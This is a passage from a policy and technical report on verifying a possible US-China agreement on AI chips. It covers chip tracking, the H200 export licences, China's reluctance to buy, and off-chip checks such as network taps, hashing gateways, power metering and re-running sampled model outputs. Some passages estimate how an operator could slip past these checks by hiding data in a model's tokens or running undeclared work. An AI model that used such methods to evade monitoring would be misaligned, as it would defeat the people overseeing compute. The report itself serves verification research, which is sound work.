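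Inspectors could make this harder by recording the chips' public keys on the first visit, then returning at short notice and having 50 chips of their choice run a demanding calculation. They would then switch those chips off and check that the same 50 keys stopped responding. A cheap stand-in could stop responding at the right time, but it could not do the calculation. Inspectors would use the signals to decide where to go, and check during the visits whether the signals were reliable.

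Even then, the system would cover only declared chips and would not show what they were computing. It would also expose information the two governments might prefer to hide, such as how many chips at a site are working and when a large cluster shuts down for maintenance.

Most of the engineering in the enforcement system would carry over to a system run under an agreement, including the servers, the protocol and the experience of handling false alarms. But enforcement is simple because BIS is willing to trust what Nvidia says about the keys, and the joint body could not rely on that trust.

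### Which should come first?

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues for starting with enforcement. It recommends identifying mechanisms that are ready now, such as country-level location checks, while the government funds research on more demanding ones. It lists verifying future international agreements as one possible use. It also concedes that commercial security features must become much stronger before they can resist a well-resourced attacker who holds the chip. On this view, enforcement would fund the work of strengthening them.

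Later events support the part about scale. Within a year of its announcement, Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, which a treaty proposal probably could not have achieved so quickly. But the deployment will mostly test the system on customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, so it will provide little evidence of how well the system would work against a government that has decided to cheat.

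Several sources give reasons for caution. The Fudan University scholars object to one-way disclosure to Washington. CSIS points to the backlash over the H20. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that owners may reject chips that have to "call home" with information about their activity, and they want several states to control the rules. They do not oppose enforcement tracking, which they treat as a limited early use of the technology. But if their requirements are right, a system in which Nvidia controls the keys and BIS receives the reports is a poor starting point. By the time talks began, Washington would have a working system and little wish to rebuild it for China's benefit.

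This danger seems real but smaller for the hardware than for the institutions around it. Nvidia controlled the H100's keys before anyone required tracking, and a timed check adds only software. Chips also lose importance quickly as newer ones replace them, but a reporting duty in American law or an industry of BIS-certified contractors could last much longer.

Starting with enforcement is therefore reasonable if the requirement covers little more than location. Congress could make a later agreement easier by also requiring a published protocol and firmware that can accept a second government's signature, both of which would be easy to add while engineers are still designing the system. Starting with enforcement is harder to justify for remote licences and built-in performance limits, because they would put into the hardware the powers that Beijing says it fears.

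### Easier exports for safer chips

The US government has considered trading access for safeguards since at least October 2023. When BIS tightened the chip controls that month, it asked for technical ways to limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and said it could exempt chips that included them. According to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described offline licensing, in which a chip needs a special licence to operate, and a "fixed set", in which network restrictions stop buyers from combining chips into large clusters.

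CNAS's 2024 paper turned the idea into a commercial incentive. The Commerce Department would publish a list of security features, and chips with those features would be exempt from *new* export restrictions. The paper also described limiting the bandwidth between chips, so that a buyer could run models but not link enough chips to train a leading one.

Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, wrote the proposal out as a draft rule in 2025. Burga, then at the Institute for Progress, started from an exception that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The rule would have worked like this:

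1. BIS lowers the limit to 200 chips in countries where it suspects smuggling, such as Malaysia and Singapore.
2. A chipmaker applies for a "High Security" certificate for one of its models. It has to show that the chip can prove it has not moved to a forbidden country, or that its performance drops sharply if someone misuses it. Either feature must resist tampering or reveal it.
3. Buyers of certified chips get the old limit of 1,700 back.
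4. The exporter reports regularly to BIS, which can revoke the certificate if someone defeats the safeguard.

Burga cites as precedent a 2016 rule that let companies move controlled data abroad more freely if they encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it. This is decent evidence that regulators can spread a security feature by rewarding companies that adopt it, although encryption was already a mature technology, unlike tamper-resistant AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the country tiers that the draft relied on, so BIS would have to attach the idea to a different rule.

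Burga says such chips should not go to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat the safeguards. Because the draft only tightens existing limits, its worst outcome is mild. If the safeguards failed, buyers would have no more chips than before. An offer to China would lack that protection because it would supply additional chips. The best-developed proposal for trading chip access for safeguards therefore excludes China, the country an agreement would most need, and any offer to China would have to address the risk that its government might defeat the safeguards.

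### The H200 licences

In January 2026, the US government agreed to the sale of powerful chips to China without asking for on-chip verification in return. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describe the terms. The policy covered chips below set levels of speed and memory bandwidth, and a 25% tariff applied specifically to two of them, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

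| Condition | What someone can check | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% payment to the US government | Customs collects it when the chips enter the United States | Nothing, but it reveals nothing about use |
| Sales to China at most half of all US sales of the same model | BIS receives the exporter's sales figures | The accuracy of those figures |
| Testing by an independent American laboratory | The chip's performance matches the application | Anything that happens after the test |
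| No military, intelligence or weapons users | Exporters collect customers' names and screening plans | Who uses the chips in China |
| No remote access for barred users | The buyer lists proposed remote users in countries of concern | Who actually logs in |
| No delay to American customers | Very little, unless a customer complains | How factories allocate their capacity |

The laboratory test is also meant to let the government charge a tariff. Factories outside the United States make these chips, so testing them on American soil forces the seller to import them. IAPS thinks courts might strike down the payment, and that it would raise at most about $6.75 billion.

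The cap was generous. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. The cap was half of those American sales, or about 850,000 chips, with roughly twice the computing power that CNAS expected China's own factories to produce in 2026. BIS could also raise the cap, which was administration policy and not law, at any time.

IAPS concludes that BIS would have "almost zero leverage" once the chips arrived. An H200 has no kill switch, and a buyer that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips has little to fear from losing the next order. CNAS suggests requiring location checks, which would show whether chips had moved to a suspicious site. But a Chinese cloud company could give the army remote access to the chips without moving them, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services. The licence terms are a very weak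 model for treaty verification because they establish what a chip can do before it is exported but almost nothing about what it does afterwards.

The sales then went badly, for reasons mostly unrelated to these weaknesses. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

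By then China was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing had begun letting some chips in by August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

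On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter, and about 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because IAPS's estimate of the tariff implies a price of about $30,000 per chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported figure of 600,000 is too high.

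### Why China hesitated to buy

Chinese companies wanted the H200, and Alibaba and ByteDance both hoped to buy it. As Emerging Technology Observatory summarises it, the case for buying is that China has plenty of engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power. The business newspaper *Securities Times* reported that chips like the H100 and H200 are still better suited to demanding training work.

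Commentators who opposed buying made four main arguments:

- **Dependence.** Chinese companies had already built systems around the H20 when Washington cut it off. *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the loss of trust.
- **Domestic industry.** Chinese chipmakers need customers and experience at scale, and every H200 order takes some of both away.
- **Security.** The backdoor allegations against the H20 also made people suspicious of the H200.
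- **Software.** Engineers who build on Nvidia's CUDA platform find it expensive to move to Huawei's equivalent later.

American supporters of the sales have strengthened the first and last of these arguments. Chinese officials can read the argument by Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American software.

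Beijing never formally banned H200s. Early in 2026 customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter China, and companies were told not to buy them "unless necessary". The government later authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy about 400,000, and considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a quota of Chinese chips too. CNAS thinks the ambiguity, whether deliberate or not, preserved Beijing's leverage before a summit and protected demand for Huawei's chips.

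Attaching verification to the sales would help with only one of these four objections. A chip that Chinese experts had inspected, with firmware they had to approve, would raise less suspicion. It would compete with Huawei just as much, and engineers would still write software for CUDA. The dependence could get worse, because Washington could then stop sales over an alleged violation as well as over a change of policy.

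### What a sales ban would leave to offer

The package of chip bills bound for the annual defence bill would prevent the US from offering China the more attractive chips under an agreement. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the measure became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028.

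The president could still offer the H200, but by mid-2028 it would be about four years old, and Beijing already keeps most of the supply out of China. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, another concession American negotiators might have offered.

A Chinese negotiator has little reason to value BIS's H200 policy, because BIS can change it at any time. If Congress wrote an exception into law for chips sold under an approved agreement, a later administration could not cancel it just by changing a rule. Such an exception may be easier to pass now that Nvidia says it has confidence in Congress to decide which chips can go to China and in what quantities.

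### Whether either side would believe the offer

Many in Washington would see a chips-for-verification deal as a subsidy to a rival. CNAS argues that every advanced chip sent to China strengthens its AI industry. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". These objections concern ordinary sales, but they also apply to a badly designed deal.

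Selling chips to China in exchange for verification makes sense for Washington only if it can then check computing power it could not otherwise see, above all the data centres full of Huawei's Ascend chips. If the United States sold China 850,000 H200s and received location reports only from those chips, it would be monitoring computing power it had just supplied, while China's own chips remained unchecked.

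Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip access is unlikely to win major concessions for long, because smuggling and more efficient algorithms are weakening the controls and erratic American policy makes planning difficult even for allies. It may overstate how much the controls have weakened, since CNAS notes that Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as their critical bottleneck. But if the value of American chips is falling, Washington has a reason to make an offer sooner.

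Staging the deliveries would answer part of the subsidy objection. If chips arrive at a steady rate r and a violation takes time t to detect, China can receive at most r × t chips between breaking the agreement and losing the supply. At 50,000 chips a quarter and six months to detection, that is 100,000 chips, compared with all 850,000 if they arrived at once. Staged deliveries would also give BIS the leverage that IAPS says it lacks, because the buyer would always be waiting for more chips.

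This is where the two governments' needs conflict. Washington would trust the offer more if it could stop the supply quickly, and that is exactly what Beijing fears after the H20. A few terms could narrow the gap:

- Chips already delivered keep working whatever happens, with no licence server and no remote shutdown.
- The United States can stop deliveries only after a joint inquiry, or after China refuses an inspection.
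- China pays on delivery, so a stoppage costs it only future chips.
- China holds something it can also suspend, such as rare-earth exports or the inspectors' access to Ascend sites.

The first term is probably necessary, but it would be the hardest to get through Congress because it gives up any control over the chips after a violation. The second would not please hawks on either side, and a slow inquiry would increase t and therefore the number of chips at risk.

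Access to chips in third countries might be easier to trade than the chips themselves. In exchange for inspections of Ascend sites, BIS could license remote access to data centres in a country such as Malaysia, where American and Chinese inspectors could visit them. Washington could cut off access at once, and no American chips would enter China to compete with Huawei's. Chinese companies would depend on the United States even more than if they owned the hardware, but many already rent computing abroad on those terms.

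The two governments now have a place to discuss such an offer. In September they agreed to hold an official "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation. Trump and Xi have since agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, though Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

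A first trade could be small enough that its failure would do little harm to either side. Several Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. The United States could license another 10,000 for one declared site in exchange for repeated inspections of one Ascend data centre, and China could inspect an American site of similar size. If Beijing refused, Washington would learn, with little lost, that chips are the wrong thing to offer.

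## Verification that does not depend on American chips

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a data centre without trusting any of its AI chips. They can record the traffic on its cables, meter its electricity, seal its servers, film its aisles and rerun a sample of its work on a separate computer. These off-chip methods work on a Huawei Ascend as well as on an Nvidia H200, so they could cover the large share of China's computing that a feature on American chips would not. Their main drawback is that inspectors have to infer from outside what the chips are doing.

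### Recording traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The German stock exchange already uses taps to record trading traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps on the links between its servers would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, because those links carry far more data.

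Neither government would let the other read its companies' traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that gives the foreign inspector only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. It works like this:

1. Each side's device commits to a random number before seeing the other's. Combining the two gives a number that neither side controls.
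2. The gateway writes these numbers into the spare fields of each data packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't hide messages in the fields or the timing.
3. The inspector's processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes out, over optical fibre.
4. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else left.
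5. The operator keeps the original data, and the inspector can later demand the data behind any hash.

The two sides don't need a processor that both trust. Both must trust the optical splitter, but it is only two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The hashes stop the operator from later changing its account of what entered and left. They don't show whether the work was allowed, or reveal hidden work whose results stay inside. Results could also leak out slowly in the model's answers. If the later checks tolerate small numerical differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, that a model writes. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days.

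Most of the gateway's parts exist, but the complete device still needs a hardware demonstration, which the designers expect to take a small team of engineers a few months. The design assumes that the data centre has no other connection to the outside, so someone has to check for hidden radios and signals on the power lines.

### Power, seals and people

Power meters can help find hidden work that stays inside a data center. Inspectors estimate how much time and electricity the declared jobs should need, then compare the estimate with readings from each rack or server. Excess consumption, or declared jobs that run oddly slowly, may indicate hidden work. The meters are simple, but estimating consumption accurately is an unsolved research problem. Even if inspectors could estimate it to within 5%, a site the size of Huawei's in Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could still hide work on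 about 4,000 of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends off-chip methods mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going undeclared.

A newer idea is to leave no room for a hidden job by filling a server's free memory with random data and demanding pieces of it at short notice. This interrupts normal work, and engineers have only begun to test it.

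Sealed enclosures protect the other equipment. Technicians can fit a case like a FlexHEG's around an existing server, and inspectors can then check a random sample of the seals for signs that someone has opened the server to rewire it. This method is less mature than metering. A capable state might open a server without leaving signs, so guards would probably have to watch the enclosures as well.

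Cameras and resident inspectors are ready now. Inspectors count the chips, trace the cables, install tamper-evident cameras and return without warning. These measures can show that declared chips are still in place and that no cable bypasses the gateway, but not what the chips are computing. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven use on-site inspectors and only three re-run declared work.

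Inspectors could also check a physical limit on training. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while answering users only requires text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. However, the limit will weaken as researchers learn to train models over slower connections, and it would not prevent dangerous uses of finished models.

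### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check what the chips computed by repeating some of it. They pick hashes at random, and the operator supplies the model, a log of how the job ran, and the data from which those hashes were made. A separate computer confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the job again and compares the new output with the original. If the outputs match, the declared model very probably produced the declared output.

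The comparison is harder than it sounds, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format cannot represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. AI chips add long lists of numbers, and their circuits determine part of the order in which the numbers are added. Badash and colleagues ran the same four-term sum on two Nvidia chips, and the A100 returned 0.0020 while the L40S returned 0.

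A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set always to choose the most likely token, produced 80 different outputs when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

Most of this variation isn't random. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got results identical to the last bit by using the same type of Nvidia chip, software, model, division of work between chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). The exceptions were a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An operator who logs these details can't easily explain away a mismatch, and rerunning the work with the settings from a false log would usually produce different rounding errors.

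*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes software that gives identical results regardless of batch size, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek wanted this for debugging and stable training. It would also make it easier to verify work by re-running it, but Cankaya points out that the outputs would no longer show whether the operator had slipped extra requests into a batch.

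None of this makes different types of chip agree with each other. According to Khattak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, the arithmetic circuits differ in ways that software cannot override. An inspector therefore has three choices:

| Re-run the work on | Match with honest work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same type of chip | Exact | The rival designed the chip and may have doctored it |
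| Ordinary processors that imitate the chip | Exact | Slow, and someone must first work out how the chip rounds |
| The inspector's own AI chips | Approximate | Small violations can hide in the tolerance |

Cankaya has shown that an emulator running on ordinary processors can reproduce the work of an Nvidia chip, matching every one of 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips, and only the running of finished models, not training. For a large model, Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation. With ten times the requests and much longer texts, the total would be at least 2,750 processors.

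### An Ascend cluster and a Nvidia cluster

Suppose China declares a cluster of Ascend chips and the United States declares a cluster of Nvidia chips. Each cluster answers ten million requests a day, and each government promises that its cluster runs only one approved model. Both clusters have a gateway that records hashes, and each day inspectors re-run 3,200 random requests from each cluster.

If an operator misreports a share q of its records and inspectors re-run k of them, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, as with sampling chips.

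An operator who secretly used a banned model for 0.1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, would have a 96% chance of being caught on the first day. At 0.01%, the chance would be 27% on the first day and 96% within ten days. The total number of requests has almost no effect on these chances.

Chinese inspectors would have the easier job. They could re-run the samples on Nvidia chips inside the American data centre, then repeat some in an emulator running on Chinese processors. To guard against a doctored Nvidia chip, they would give it the inputs but not the answer the Americans had declared. A small Chinese-made controller would hold that answer and compare it with the chip's output.

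American inspectors could use the same procedure with Ascend chips supplied by China, provided those chips repeat their own results as reliably as Nvidia chips do. Cankaya expects the general principles to carry over to other makers' hardware but tested only Nvidia's. Without an Ascend emulator, the Americans would check the work independently by re-running it on Nvidia chips and accepting small differences in the results.

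*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large those differences are. It reports results from about 100,000 synthetic models run on several makes of chip. The Ascend 910B matched the Nvidia H200 within a small tolerance 95% of the time, compared with 99.8% for AMD's chip and 99.6% for Intel's. The causes of the mismatches included faulty software, different handling of exceptional values and differences in instruction scheduling.

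At that rate, 3,200 honest samples would produce about 160 false alarms a day, while an operator cheating on 0.1% of requests would add about three true alarms. The rate for a real language model could be quite different, because Wen and colleagues assembled their models at random from parts of existing ones. But the example shows why simply comparing an Ascend chip with an Nvidia chip would be a poor first test.

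A statistical test can do better by scoring how much each answer differs from the expected one. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same random seed. Their method needed only 300 tokens to detect an operator switching to a cruder, compressed version of a model. When they allowed for two types of Nvidia chip, however, the wider tolerance made one small change to a model's settings harder to detect. Allowing for both Ascend and Nvidia chips would presumably widen the tolerance further.

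The Americans should therefore use both checks. An exact match on an Ascend leaves almost no room for hidden messages in the answers, and a rough match on an American-controlled machine limits how far a doctored Ascend could stray from correct arithmetic. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a similar combination, with an isolated copy of the operator's system and a looser check on a device the inspector controls. It would help if the model already ran on both kinds of chip. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has tested, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, its method of dividing V4 between chips.

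Even then, the re-runs would cover only declared requests. Inspectors would need power meters and memory checks to detect work whose results never left the building. A training run would also be harder to repeat exactly, because training software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive.

### The checking computer

The re-runs need a computer that the inspector can trust to report the true result and the operator can trust to reveal nothing beyond that result, because it handles secret models and customers' data.

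*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposed putting three small, isolated clusters inside the operator's data centre. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same data, and a result leaves only if they agree. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives the wrong answer, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a fault.

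This again raises the problem of trusting a rival's chip, but for perhaps three racks of equipment, which guards can watch closely, instead of tens of thousands of accelerators. The secrecy requirement is stricter, though, because the inspector's programmable machines would handle the operator's most valuable data. According to Cankaya's overview, even a few leaked bits could matter, and a malicious machine could leak one by deliberately disagreeing with the others. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many such disagreements to tolerate.

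Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, could eventually make the checking computer unnecessary. They are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove that a small model computed a single token correctly.

### What remains of the export-control obstacle

Off-chip devices avoid the hardest part of the problem because nobody has to share the design of an accelerator. The gateway and the controllers can use fairly simple programmable chips. Each government could make the devices it relies on, or buy some from a third country, and the devices' design could be public.

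A gateway that only records traffic doesn't help anyone use an Ascend chip, so its American supplier would have a better defence against the charge of "servicing" a prohibited chip than someone who writes the chip's firmware. The supplier would still be wise to get authorisation from BIS first.

The re-runs need matching chips, but those chips need not cross a border. Chinese inspectors could direct re-runs on Nvidia chips that stay in an American data centre, though they still could not practise on the newest chips at home. Americans who used Ascend chips to re-run work in China would probably go beyond the technical analysis that BIS has promised not to punish, so they would need authorisation.

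An emulator fits the present rules much better. An American laboratory could buy an Ascend, work out how it rounds and publish the results. BIS's promise would probably cover this. Badash and colleagues did similar work on Nvidia chips, feeding them chosen numbers to reveal the order in which the chips add and how they round. Chinese engineers could do the same with the H200s they already own.

Export controls would therefore still require a few permissions, but they would obstruct these methods far less than they would obstruct joint work on a chip. Permission to put foreign equipment and inspectors inside important data centres would probably be harder to get.

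### How soon the methods could be ready

Physical inspections could begin as soon as the governments agreed to them. The design goal in Cankaya's overview is a full system of taps and re-runs that can be deployed within weeks or months, but engineers first have to build the system and let experts attack it. Scher and Thiergart, as cited earlier, estimate that added security processors and enclosures would take one to three years and new chips two to five. They think one version of the retrofit could be designed and tested in less than two years.

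An agreement reached before then would have to rely on human inspectors. The notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, propose either continuous on-site monitoring or switching chips off until remote methods mature. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off regardless of who made it, but a government would give up a great deal by agreeing to switch off its best data centres.

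### The case for on-chip features

On-chip features are still worth developing because the off-chip methods would be intrusive and expensive to run for many years. A trustworthy chip could report the computations it runs without foreign equipment in the building or a permanent team of guards.

The difference would be greatest at small sites. The draft treaty discussed in If Anyone Builds It would cover clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in about two servers. Three racks of checking equipment would be out of proportion to two servers. If an agreement covered 5,000 small sites and each needed three racks, verification would require 15,000 racks and people to guard them. Operators could move chips into fewer, larger buildings, but some would have good reasons not to.

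| | On-chip features | Off-chip methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | New chips from companies that take part | Any declared chip, including Ascends and older Nvidia chips |
| View of the work | Direct | Inferred from traffic, power and samples |
| What the inspector must trust | The chip's designer and factory | Its own devices and the physical security of the site |
| Intrusion | Mostly signed reports | Foreign equipment and regular visits |
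| Running cost | Low | Guards, stored data and checking computers |
| Small sites | Practical | Expensive |

A sensible plan would start with off-chip methods at a few dozen large data centres and add on-chip features as both countries replace their chips. The early inspections would give each side experience with the other's hardware before having to rely on reports from that hardware.

### Current research

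Much of the work described above comes from small teams. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, employs Cankaya and published the system overview. The gateway's designers include people from the research-training programme MATS and Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing ways to split optical signals and wipe memory. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that workshop participants were planning small demonstrations of taps and checking clusters made from off-the-shelf parts.

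AI companies are interested in the related problem of proving to customers which model they are using. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. One method under discussion is attestation by existing chips, but a rival government could not rely on it because it requires trusting the chips' makers.

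The Chinese contribution is less direct. DeepSeek's software for repeatable results would be useful to an inspector, though the company did not develop it for that purpose. The comparison by Wen and colleagues is a better example of joint work, because researchers from universities in New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China tested an H200 and an Ascend 910B in the same machine. A natural next project would be to measure exactly how an Ascend rounds numbers and whether it always gives the same result for the same calculation. Researchers could publish all of this without using confidential files from Nvidia or Huawei.
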